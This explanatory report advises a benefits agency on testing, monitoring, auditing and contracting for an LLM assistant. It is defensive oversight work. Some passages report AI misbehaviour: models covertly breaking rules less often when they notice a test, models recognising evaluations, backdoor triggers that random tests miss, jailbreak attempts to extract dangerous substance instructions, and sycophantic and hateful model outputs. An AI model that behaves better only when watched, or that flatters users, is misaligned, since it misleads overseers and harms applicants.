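Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this idea to predict failures among far more questions than they had tested. They estimated each question's probability of producing the bad output, then looked at how quickly the highest probabilities rose as the sample grew. Let *q* be the highest failure probability one would expect among *n* questions. They found that −log *q* tends to shrink by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. They fitted a line to the ten worst questions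 in the test and extended it to larger values of *n*.

Suppose the benefits agency asks each of 1,000 questions 100 times and finds that the worst question in a typical 100 fails 2% of the time, and the worst in 1,000 fails 8% of the time. The negative natural logarithms of those rates are 3.91 and 2.53, so a tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies this value by about 0.65. Extending that pattern gives 1.63 and then 1.05. The agency would therefore forecast that the worst question in 10,000 will fail about 20% of the time, and the worst in a month of 100,000 about 35% of the time.

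The researchers tested the method mainly on attempts to make Claude models from 2024 give instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Over a wider range of test sizes, the forecasts were off by an average factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous mistake because it gives developers false confidence.

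Two other experiments are closer to the agency's situation. In one, researchers asked a model each question at least 100 times and searched the replies for a key word that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast when at least one question would get the key word in more than half of its replies. The other experiment involved no hostile users. Researchers gave a model many different standing instructions and forecast the highest chance that any of them would lead it to choose a harmful action in a multiple-choice question. Their forecasts were off by about five percentage points on average.

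These forecasts assume that future questions come from the same population as the test questions. The deployments in the study were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, although Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend further. A developer deciding which risks to investigate can tolerate a tenfold error, but a forecast that imprecise would be useless in a contract, because the agency could not tell a failure rate of 0.3% from one of 3%. The method also needs about 100,000 graded answers in the example above, so the agency would have to rely on a model grader and accept its errors. The method is best suited to finding failures that the vendor should fix before the acceptance test.

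### The limit of testing

Suppose the agency wants to show that a catastrophic reply, such as one that encourages suicide, will happen less than once a year on average. The assistant answers 1.2 million questions a year, so by the rule of three the agency would need about 3.6 million test questions, or three years of traffic, without a single failure. For any period, showing with 95% confidence that there will be less than one failure per period on average takes about three periods' worth of answers without a failure.

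Engineers faced this problem in its most extreme form when computers began to control aircraft. The usual requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated what a perfect test could show to someone who began with no opinion about the failure rate. After a period *t*₀ without failure, the chance of surviving a further period *t* is:

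*t*₀ / (*t* + *t*₀)

If the software has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is a 50% chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. To have a 50% chance of a billion more hours without a failure, someone must first observe a billion, which takes about 114,000 years. The formula also works approximately for questions. If the benefits assistant answers 3,000 test questions without a severe error, its chance of answering the next 100,000 without one is 3,000 / (3,000 + 100,000), or about 3%.

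In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* reached the same conclusion with a different argument. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure. Butler and Finelli made an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than in real use, but they also pointed out that testers have to judge whether each answer is correct. A computer can generate 30,000 chatbot replies quickly, but judging them would take the benefits agency's caseworkers nearly 5,000 hours.

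Repeatedly testing and repairing the software does not get around the limit. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command-and-control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the average time to the next failure became 3.6 times longer, but the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Common faults appear first, so later repairs remove rarer faults and improve reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

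A vendor's record does not add much either. If a method of building software has worked on all *n* previous projects, and the buyer began with no opinion about it, the chance that it works on the next one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which is reassuring in an ordinary purchase, but the remaining 8% chance of failure is far above one in a billion. The figure also holds only if the new project resembles the old ones.

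These results apply to promises such as "the assistant will never give dangerous advice", which no affordable test could verify. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 accepts that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. The agency can still test its 1% limit, for which 3,000 questions are enough.

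### What can stand in for more testing

Butler and Finelli saw only two choices in an earlier version of their paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991): lower the reliability requirement to a level that testers can measure, or stop trying to measure it. Littlewood and Strigini preferred to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. Under guidelines in Britain's nuclear industry, for example, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

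The benefits agency can do something similar by narrowing the assistant's use. In the stratified example, the assistant makes about 490 severe errors a month, 300 of them on high-risk topics. Sending those topics to caseworkers would remove the 300. At the earlier rate of 1.5%, caseworkers would make about 75 severe errors on the same 5,000 questions, so applicants would still be better off. The agency could also have the assistant pass income questions to the ordinary eligibility calculator, which testers can check at every limit. Littlewood and Strigini recommend this kind of separation because a small, simple component is easier to verify.

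**Human review** can also make a very low failure rate easier to demonstrate. A severe error reaches an applicant only if the assistant makes one and the reviewer misses it, so:

rate reaching applicants = assistant's severe-error rate × share of those errors that reviewers miss

Suppose the assistant makes no severe errors on 299 test questions, which shows with 95% confidence that its severe error rate is below 1%. The agency then mixes 29 known severe errors into the reviewers' ordinary work, and they catch all of them. Reviewers who missed 10% of severe errors would catch all 29 only about 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹), so the agency can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 10%. Together, the two results put the rate of severe errors reaching applicants below 0.1%, using 328 cases instead of 2,995. The combined confidence is at least 90% rather than 95%, because either result could be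 wrong.

The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as real ones, and reviewers must not know when the agency is testing them. Review also takes a lot of staff time. At five minutes per reply, checking all 100,000 replies a month would take more than 50 full-time caseworkers, while checking only the 5,000 on high-risk topics would take about three.

A second LLM would be a cheaper reviewer, but the agency has to measure it on the assistant's own errors, because the two models may fail on the same questions. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 versions of the same program, written by separate teams, each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so one program's failure makes another's more likely.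 Two LLMs that read the same outdated manual would also share its mistakes. If the second model misses 10% of errors on average but half of those the assistant makes, a 1% failure rate falls to 0.5%, not the 0.1% that multiplying the two models' average rates would give.

**Staged release** limits the harm from failures that the test missed. If the agency limits the first month to 5,000 public questions instead of 100,000, an assistant with a severe-error rate of 1% would misinform roughly 50 people instead of 1,000. Good results from an earlier, internal stage with caseworkers are weaker evidence about the public website, because caseworkers ask more precise questions than applicants do. If the vendor changes the assistant between stages, the agency cannot simply add the old results to the new ones.

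## How can an agency keep checking a model that the vendor changes?

Suppose the benefits assistant passes its 3,000-question test in January. After that, the developer may release a new version of the model, the integrator may rewrite an instruction or tighten a filter, the agency may load a new edition of the manual, and applicants may start asking new kinds of questions. Any of these changes can cause drift.

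A single instruction can greatly change a model's replies. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic and pro-Hitler content in some replies after someone apparently added an instruction to "not shy away" from certain claims, according to FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. A new model version can also cause problems, even if the developer has tested it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company's tests before release had mostly looked good. An agency's assistant with the same fault might agree with an ineligible applicant who writes "I'm sure I qualify, right?"

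These two cases show that updates can do harm, but not how much a typical update changes accuracy on a task like the agency's. In 2026, a customer complained on OpenAI's developer forum of a "regression" in languages other than English between two versions of a voice model. One complaint is weak evidence, but it is a good reason to report the assistant's Spanish results separately after each update.

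### How long a version lasts

An agency can't avoid updates forever, because developers retire old models. Anthropic explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with the number of models it serves. Developers and cloud hosts publish minimum notice periods, though these vary widely:

| Service | Minimum notice before retirement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available models | Six months |
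| OpenAI, specialised versions | Three months |
| OpenAI, previews | Can be as short as two weeks |
| Anthropic's *Model deprecations* | 60 days |
| AWS's *Model lifecycle*, models launched since 7 September 2026 | Six months or 45 days, depending on the model |
| Microsoft, previews with no replacement | 30 days |

A vendor can change or depart from these published policies. An older version of Anthropic's policy promised at least six months' notice. OpenAI's policy makes an exception for safety and compliance. OpenAI gave three months' notice that it will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, although both appear to be ordinary, generally available models. An agency that needs six months' notice should therefore require it in its contract. The integrator can then decide whether it can meet that term by switching to another host or model.

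The end date also depends on who runs the model. OpenAI's January 2027 date applies to its own service. For the same version of GPT-4.1, Microsoft has listed end dates of 14 October 2026 on its commercial cloud and 14 October 2027 on its government cloud. Staff who use a chat application may get less warning than developers. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove four models from ChatGPT on 13 February, but it did not change its developer service at that time.

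Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and retired it 14 months later. If every model lasted that long, an agency with a three-year contract would have to change models at least twice, so when it signs, it should budget for testing each replacement.

### Controlling the changes

The benefits agency can first ask for **a fixed version for a stated term**. The instructions, filters and search settings should stay fixed along with the model, and the term should last no longer than the developer has promised to keep the model. Anthropic, for example, says it will not retire Claude Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027, so an agency that signed in December 2026 could fix that version for about 11 months.

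An agency that keeps a fixed version misses out on better models, which appear often. Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, told FedScoop in 2025 that "every week" brought a model that might outperform the others. Security is a more urgent problem. If researchers find a way to make the assistant reveal applicants' personal details, the fix should not have to wait until the term ends. The contract can let the integrator make urgent security fixes at once, as long as it tells the agency the same day and the agency tests the changed assistant afterwards.

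**Notice before a change** gives the agency time to test. GSA's seven-day notice can come after the change, so it does not guarantee time to test. Developers warn their own customers, but the agency is usually the integrator's customer, so the warnings may not reach it. Anthropic tells firms that use its models through cloud platforms to check the retirement dates rather than rely on an email. The agency should have a named official check these dates every month.

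The notice has to be long enough for the grading. To finish the 500 hours of a full test in 30 days, the agency would need about three full-time caseworkers. The agency can save time by matching the test to the change:

| What changes | Who changes it | Test before release |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Developer | Full test on new, withheld questions |
| Instructions or filters | Integrator | Smaller random test, plus every rule the agency can list |
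| Policy manual | Agency | Questions about the changed rules, plus a sample of others |

**Running both versions side by side** shows whether the new one is worse. OpenAI advises customers to send representative requests to both models before switching. Suppose the agency asks both versions the same 3,000 new questions. The old version makes severe errors on ten and the new one on 19, and four of those questions are the same. Those four don't help compare the versions, which leaves six errors made only by the old version and 15 made only by the new one. If the versions were equally good, each of these 21 errors would be equally likely to come from either, and the new version would make 15 or more of them only about 4% of the time.

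The new version is therefore probably worse, yet it passes the acceptance test, which allows 20 severe errors. The contract should state whether a new version must only meet the limits or must also be at least as good as the old one. The second rule protects applicants better, but it penalises a vendor whose first version was unusually good. A reasonable compromise lets the agency refuse an optional update that makes the assistant worse, but applies only the contract's limits when the vendor is about to withdraw the old model.

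It can also be impossible to run the old and new versions side by side. When Microsoft retires a version, it automatically upgrades customers on its standard deployment types, region by region. The upgrade can happen before the new version is separately available in a customer's region, so an agency there might not be able to try it first. The agency should ask where else the integrator could run the test.

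**The right to return to the old version** is useful when testers miss a fault in the new one. It lasts only as long as someone still runs the old version, so the agency should switch well before the retirement date. If it switches on the last day, its only fallback is to have caseworkers do the work. In some cases OpenAI will sell dedicated capacity that keeps a model available after its shutdown date.

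An agency may be unable to recreate old settings, even with a complete record of them, because the vendor can remove them. Anthropic removed three settings from the October 2026 version of its developer interface, including "temperature", which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. An integrator that had used a low temperature to make answers more consistent would need another way to do so. OpenAI scheduled a tool for testing models and a feature that stored customers' reusable instructions to close on 30 November 2026. The agency should therefore keep copies of its test records and instructions outside the vendor's tools.

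### GSA's repeated tests on USAi

GSA tests models repeatedly on USAi, the shared platform it opened to federal agencies in August 2025. Before a model joins, GSA checks it for safety problems such as hate speech, measures how well it answers questions, and has testers attack it, according to FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* (2025). Whitman says GSA tests models without standing instructions, then with ordinary ones, then with "negative" ones. This helps separate the model's behaviour from the effect of its instructions, which apparently caused Grok's outburst.

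Agencies can also run their own tests. GSA's *AI strategies and compliance plan* (2025) describes a console where they can run standard sets of tests, compare models' outputs side by side and export the results. They can also add custom tests, according to FedTech's *Tech Trends 2026* (2025). The platform records how people use the models and how the models perform, partly so that officials can detect drift.

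Federal agencies can see scores on the platform, but GSA does not appear to have published any by early December 2026. In February Whitman promised a public report on the platform's first six months, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says* (2026). Without published scores, outsiders can't tell how often an update makes a model worse, or whether GSA's tests would detect it. The methods may still change. In March GSA agreed to work with a centre at NIST on ways to evaluate models before release and tools for measuring them afterwards, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026).

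Agencies now pay a platform fee plus usage costs for USAi, which used to be free, and a GSA official argued in October that GSA saves them months by doing the "boring" work of buying and testing (FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026)). That is a good argument for having GSA run the tests every agency needs, such as those for hate speech. But GSA approves models by family, so a state agency would still need to test its own assistant even if it could see GSA's scores.

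### A monthly check on live answers

To catch unexpected drift, such as a new kind of question, which tests before release cannot catch, the benefits agency can grade a random sample of the answers that applicants received. Agency staff should draw the sample themselves, remove personal details and judge each answer by the manual in force on the day the assistant gave it.

Suppose caseworkers grade 400 answers a month and raise an alarm if they find nine or more severe errors. An assistant exactly at the contract's limit of 1% would make four on average. The binomial formula from the acceptance test gives the chance of an alarm:

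| True rate of severe errors | Severe errors expected in 400 answers | Chance of an alarm that month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2 | 0.02% |
| 1% | 4 | 2% |
| 1.5% | 6 | 15% |
| 2% | 8 | 41% |
| 3% | 12 | 85% |

The threshold of nine errors is a compromise. An alarm at six would catch more bad months, but an assistant at the limit would set it off in about 21% of months, and staff would soon stop taking it seriously. Even at nine, that assistant has a 22% chance of setting off at least one alarm in a year. An alarm should therefore lead to an investigation before any penalty.

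Caseworkers can grade answers throughout the month and raise the alarm as soon as they confirm the ninth severe error. If the true rate of severe errors is 3%, that happens after about 300 answers on average. The agency could then send questions on the affected topics to caseworkers while it grades another 400 answers. Both samples would reach nine severe errors about once in 2,300 months if the true rate were still 1%, and 72% of the time if it had risen to 3%.

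At ten minutes of staff time per answer, the check takes about 67 hours a month and costs about $3,300, compared with $25,000 for repeating the full test every month. But the smaller sample can miss a serious problem in a single topic. In the earlier example, 5% of questions concern high-risk topics, and the assistant gets 6% of those seriously wrong. If that rate jumped to 30%, the overall rate would rise only from about 0.5% to 1.7%, and the check would trigger an alarm in just a quarter of months. To catch such problems more reliably, the agency could grade an extra 100 high-risk answers a month and give them their own threshold.

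### Catching smaller shifts

The monthly alarm counts only the current month's errors. Seven severe errors in one month could easily be bad luck, but seven every month almost certainly means that the rate has risen above 1%, and the nine-error rule would never be triggered.

A cumulative sum chart, which factories have long used to monitor production, adds up the evidence over time. The agency chooses a reference number between the count it can accept and the count it wants to detect. With four errors expected at 1% and six at 1.5%, it could choose five. Each month it updates a running score:

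new score = old score + severe errors this month − 5

If the score is negative, the agency resets it to zero so that a long good period cannot hide a later decline. The agency raises an alarm when the score reaches six. With seven errors a month, the score rises to two, then four, then six, so the alarm comes in the third month.

With samples of 400, the chart is modestly better than the nine-error rule. If the error rate rises to 1.5%, the chart takes an average of about 5.8 months to raise an alarm, compared with 6.6 for the rule. It also gives fewer false alarms, about one every 69 months instead of every 48 for an assistant at exactly 1%. The two methods detect a sudden jump to 2% about equally fast. The chart needs no extra grading, so the agency can use both, though together they will produce more false alarms than either alone. The agency should restart the chart after each new version,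 because the old model's errors are poor evidence about the new one.

### Test questions that leak or age

When the agency sends a test question to a hosted assistant, the text passes through computers that the vendor or its suppliers control. Someone could add the question to a training set, or an engineer could see it in a log and fix that one answer. Using each question only once prevents this from inflating later scores, but makes results harder to compare over time.

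The agency can keep a small fixed set of test questions and compare the assistant's errors on it with its errors on new questions. Suppose the assistant makes one severe error on 300 old questions and nine on 300 new ones. If both sets were equally hard for it, a split at least that favourable to the old set would happen only about 1% of the time. The vendor may have tuned the assistant to the old questions, or applicants may have started asking harder ones. To find out which, testers can change the facts in the old questions, for example by giving the household a different size and income. If the assistant fails on the changed questions even though they are no harder, it probably learned the old answers rather than the rule.

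Test questions go out of date when program rules change. SNAP's income limits change every October, so an assistant that correctly uses the new limit would fail against a reference answer from September. Each reference answer should list its date and the section of the manual it depends on. When the agency changes a section, it can find every affected question and rewrite or retire it.

### When a model recognises a test

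A model can sometimes tell a test from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) examined this with 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a random test example as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for pure guessing. Later models may do better at this.

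Recognising a test can also change what a model does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) studied whether models secretly broke rules, for example by withholding information. The models did so less often when their written reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test. The researchers altered that reasoning and found that awareness of the test was part of the cause. This is good evidence that a safety test can make a model look better behaved than it is. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary accuracy, because a model that doesn't know the income limit can't produce it just by noticing a test.

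Sending test questions through the public website among ordinary traffic also makes them harder to recognise. The benefits agency should keep the spelling mistakes and missing details found in applicants' questions, and avoid telltale phrases such as "answer the following question". The monthly sample also helps because it consists of real conversations. If the assistant makes severe errors in 0.5% of test replies but 2% of live ones over several months, officials should trust the live figure and investigate the gap. The assistant may be recognising the tests, but a change in applicants' questions is a more likely explanation.

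## What should a vendor have to open to audit?

The benefits agency can see from the monthly check that severe errors have risen, but it often can't tell why, because the vendor holds much of the evidence. To examine that evidence, the agency needs a right to audit in its contract. In an audit, someone independent of the vendor compares the system and its records with what the contract requires.

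An auditor can have four levels of access:

| What the vendor opens | What the auditor can learn | A question it could answer for the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| The running system, through queries | How often the system is wrong, and on which topics | Does the assistant meet the 1% limit on severe errors? |
| Logs and configuration | Which version answered, what it retrieved and what has changed | Why did it tell a student on 5 June that she was ineligible? |
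| The vendor's own test records | What the vendor tested, found and did about it | Did the integrator know of the fault before the update? |
| The model's internals and training information | What the model learned from, and some of what it might do in untried situations | Did anyone train it on applicants' records? |

An auditor might be able to explain a fault without examining the model's parameters. Suppose severe errors double in June. The auditor might find from the queries that all the new errors concern students. The logs might then show that the search began returning an old section of the manual on 3 June, after the integrator changed a setting, and the test records might show that the integrator didn't test the change on student questions first.

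Even if the search had returned the right passage and the model had misread it, the integrator could have rewritten the instructions or switched models without knowing which parameters were responsible. The first three levels are therefore enough to check most claims about accuracy.

A vendor should first let the auditor query its system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access, because queries give concrete evidence of how a particular system behaves. The auditor has to query the configuration that the public uses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that a new filter, search source or routing rule can change a system's behaviour while the model stays the same. The auditor therefore also needs the configuration records, to check that the tested configuration is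 the one in public use.

### What queries can miss

"Black-box" access lets an auditor query a model, while "white-box" access gives full access to its parameters and inner calculations. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that no finite number of queries can guarantee how a system will behave without further assumptions.

For an accuracy limit, random sampling makes it reasonable to assume that future questions will resemble the test questions. It helps much less in finding failures that only a rare input triggers. Suppose someone tampered with a model's training so that it misbehaves only when a message contains a particular phrase. If one question in a million contains the phrase, a random test of 3,000 questions has about a 0.3% chance of including it.

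With white-box access, auditors can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a bad output, which is usually more efficient than guessing. They can also train the model a little further to see whether a dangerous ability that the developer tried to remove comes back. But Casper and colleagues acknowledge that how to thoroughly analyze large models' inner workings was still unsolved, so even full access could not prove that nothing was hidden.

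It is also hard to tell from queries which component is responsible for a result. If the assistant never reveals personal details, the model may be withholding them, or a filter may be catching them. The agency can find out by having the integrator turn off the filter in a test copy, which does not require access to the model's internals.

An agency buying AI to detect cyberattacks has a better reason to seek white-box access, because attackers will look for rare failures. The benefits agency mainly needs to know about any training the integrator does itself. If the integrator fine-tunes a model, it should disclose the data it used, which may include applicants' records.

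### The vendors' case

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of firms that sell to the US government, told GSA that integrators cannot see a model's architecture, its training data or the developer's internal tests. It added that major developers do not negotiate terms for individual customers. The Association for Competitive Technology (ACT) said that contractors also cannot audit the training decisions behind open-weight models.

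Both groups want lighter duties, but they are right that an integrator cannot hand over records it never had. The coalition also accepted that a contractor can document its own work, including its prompts, its checks on document search and its samples of outputs. Those records cover most of what the benefits agency needs beyond queries.

Vendors also worry that a competitor could copy an integrator's instructions, or that an attacker who knew how the filters worked could try to get around them. The risk is greater for the model itself, because a thief who copied its parameters could run it without the developer's safeguards.

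Audits of the model's developer are also expensive. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit for leading AI companies. They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that the lightest audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the next level $1 million or more. On a $400,000 order, even the lightest audit could cost more than the assistant. These audits examine risks such as misuse and theft of the model, so the agency would not learn from them whether its assistant gets student eligibility right. A small agency should ask for any audit report the developer already has, and leave new audits to a central buyer such as GSA, which can spread the cost over many agencies.

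Other industries have found ways to let auditors see secrets without taking them away:

- **Secure rooms.** Auditors examine the material on the company's premises or on a computer it controls. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities.
- **Controlled remote access.** Auditors run tests through an interface that returns results but does not let them copy the model. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that also keeps the evaluator's tests private, though only on small systems outside everyday use.
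- **Independent auditors under confidentiality agreements.** The auditor sees the secret material and the customer sees only the findings. The agreement makes the auditor liable for leaks.

Casper and colleagues argue that such measures could reduce the risk of leaks to about that posed by a developer's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. This is plausible, but they give no measurements. For the benefits agency, a secure room would suit the integrator's instructions and detailed test records. The agency will struggle to act on the report unless the auditor is free to take away the error counts and enough evidence to support each finding.

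### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City has required audits of some commercial AI since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tools every year for differences by sex and race, and must publish a summary. The law covers discrimination, not accuracy, but its results are useful to anyone writing an audit rule.

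*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students searched for audits published by 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found only 18 audits and 13 of the notices that employers must give to job applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because the law lets employers decide whether a tool influences their decisions enough to be covered. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

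The published audits may also have been unusually favourable. Each reports impact ratios. An impact ratio is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the most selected group. If employers select 40% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below that threshold. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said many, if not most, tools on the market fell below it. Several also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

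*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined a larger set of 116 audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. Some auditors had used invented data, including applicants' scores from a random number generator. Many reports gave no version number for the tool, and some employers or auditors replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address.

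Missing data was the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 women and half of the men, so the ratio for women is 0.9. If the tool also rejected 50 applicants of unknown sex, and all of them were women, the true ratio would be 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in a worst case like this. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants belonged to each group in the same proportions as the known applicants.

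The city did little to find these problems. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The city's hotline misrouted 75% of the auditors' test calls, so they never reached the department in charge. That department had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

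Some of those concerned the auditors' independence, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm carries out such audits, so it may gain from stricter enforcement. The city agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations beyond those that people report, citing limited resources and no evidence of widespread non-compliance. However, a lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when most test complaints don't get where they should.

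A public buyer can avoid several of these weaknesses because it knows its system is subject to audit and can set the limit and choose the auditor. Wright and colleagues could not tell whether New York's law had reduced discrimination, so the city's experience does not show that a better audit rule would improve the tools. There is better evidence that auditors who have the underlying records can correct a vendor's or agency's figures, as they did for New York City's business chatbot.

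Independent audits of the models themselves are still rare. Brundage and colleagues found that by December 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have. Developers took part voluntarily and could influence what evaluators examined and published. Many of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI or promote audits, so they have an interest in expanding the field.

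### What a certificate can show

A vendor may offer a certificate instead of opening its records. The coalition asked GSA to accept documents such as SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 certificates and federal cloud security authorisations. These documents mainly cover how a company protects data. They are useful for that purpose, but they do not measure the accuracy of an assistant's answers.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, is closer to the agency's concern because it covers how an organisation manages AI. To be certified, a company must show an outside certifier that it has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, monitors its systems and tries to improve them. The standard does not set a maximum failure rate for any product. An integrator could measure its assistant carefully, record that 10% of answers are wrong, put a manager in charge and aim for 8% next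 year. That could be good management, but the error rate would still be far above the contract's 3% limit.

A certificate makes it more likely that the vendor keeps records an auditor can use. The agency should check which parts of the company the certificate covers and when it expires. It can then ask for fewer documents about the vendor's procedures, but it should still test the assistant.

### A model audit clause

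The benefits agency could add these terms to its contract. As before, the numbers are invented:

> 1. The Agency may audit the Assistant once a year, and also when a second sample confirms a monthly alarm or the Agency has reason to doubt the Contractor's reports.
> 2. The Agency may query the Assistant at any time without notice. It shall give ten working days' notice before examining records. From the day of the notice, the Contractor shall not alter or delete those records.
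> 3. For each reply, the system shall log the time, the question, the reply, the passages retrieved, any referral, and the versions of the model, instructions, filters and manual. The Agency shall receive a copy every day and keep it until three years after the contract ends.
> 4. The Contractor shall show the auditor its configuration records and all its test results, including failures. It may show trade secrets in a secure room under a confidentiality agreement.
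> 5. The Contractor shall obtain the same access to subcontractors that configure the Assistant. For the model's developer and cloud host, it shall supply the documents available to it. Before signing, it shall list any required records it cannot obtain from them.
> 6. An Agency official outside the project shall choose the auditor, and the Agency shall pay. The auditor shall not have worked for the Contractor, its subcontractors or the project team in the previous two years. The fee shall not depend on the result.
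> 7. The Contractor may correct factual mistakes in the draft report within ten working days. The Agency shall publish a summary within the following 30 days, giving the version tested, the dates, the number of questions, any exclusions and the errors in each class.
> 8. If the audit finds that the Assistant exceeds a limit, the Contractor shall correct the cause within ten working days for severe errors and 30 days for other errors. The Agency shall then retest with new questions.

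The logs need little storage. If each record takes 20 kilobytes, 100,000 questions a month produce about 72 gigabytes over three years, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Privacy is a bigger concern because people will mention their income, health and family. The agency should limit who can read the logs and remove names before the auditor sees them.

If the agency keeps its own copy of the questions and replies, neither it nor an applicant has to rely on the vendor for evidence, the way the subpostmasters did with Horizon. GSA's June 2026 draft clause called for vendor audit logs that track processing without capturing government data. An auditor cannot judge an answer that such a log leaves out, so the agency needs its own record. The draft also required vendors to preserve logs for at least 90 days after a security incident, which would be too short for many benefits disputes, as Michigan's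 slow review of MiDAS shows.

If some logs are missing, the auditor should report the error rate as a range. Suppose the auditor samples 3,000 replies, cannot find logs for 100, and finds severe errors in 12 of the rest. The severe error rate in the sample is between 0.4% and 3.7%, depending on how many of the missing replies had severe errors. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. The contract could similarly count missing replies as errors if the vendor lost or withheld the logs.

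The agency pays the auditor because an auditor who depends on the vendor for future work has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Agency staff can have a similar conflict of interest over their own project, as Phoenix's executives did, so under clause 6 someone outside the project chooses the auditor.

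The deadlines in clause 8 are short because the assistant could keep misinforming people while the vendor fixes it. The coalition suggested giving contractors 30 or 60 days to fix violations of the Unbiased AI Principles before they could owe decommissioning costs. If 2% of the assistant's replies contained severe errors, it would give about 2,000 such replies in 30 days and 4,000 in 60. It would still give roughly 900 in ten working days, so the agency should send questions on the affected topics to caseworkers until the assistant passes the retest.

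## Which failures should a vendor have to report, and how soon?

An audit or a monthly sample may not find a fault until weeks after it starts. By then an applicant, a caseworker or one of the integrator's engineers may already have seen it. The contract should require whoever first notices a fault to report it to someone who can act on it, and it has to state which events count as incidents.

| Kind of incident | Example | Who usually notices first |
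|---|---|---|
| Security breach | A stranger downloads applicants' conversations | The vendor or cloud host |
| Breach of contract | The integrator passes government data to an unauthorised firm | The vendor or an auditor |
| Wrong output | The assistant tells an eligible student that she does not qualify | The applicant or a caseworker |

Most reporting terms cover the first two kinds. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, for instance, defines an incident as an event that compromises the "availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data or services. When the assistant misinforms the student, the website is working and nobody has stolen or altered any data, so a contract that borrowed this definition would not require a report. GSA's 72-hour rule would not necessarily require one either, because it covers violations of the clause, and a single wrong answer may not be a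 violation.

The EU's rules on medical devices define an incident in a way that suits the assistant better. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes both definitions. The device definition covers any "malfunction or deterioration in the characteristics or performance", as well as inadequate information from the manufacturer. A wrong answer about student eligibility would easily meet it.

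In its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, the Coalition for Government Procurement, a vendors' association, asked GSA to delete the incident reporting section from its March 2026 draft because other federal rules already require reports of security incidents. It also objected that the draft was stricter than the EU's AI Act. The first objection is reasonable for stolen data, but the security rules it cites do not cover an assistant that gives last year's income limit. The second compares different duties, since the EU deadline is for telling a regulator, while an agency has to know soon enough to stop the wrong answers.

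### What AI laws require

Legislators have recently created duties to report serious AI incidents to governments. An agency might hope that these laws make a contract term unnecessary.

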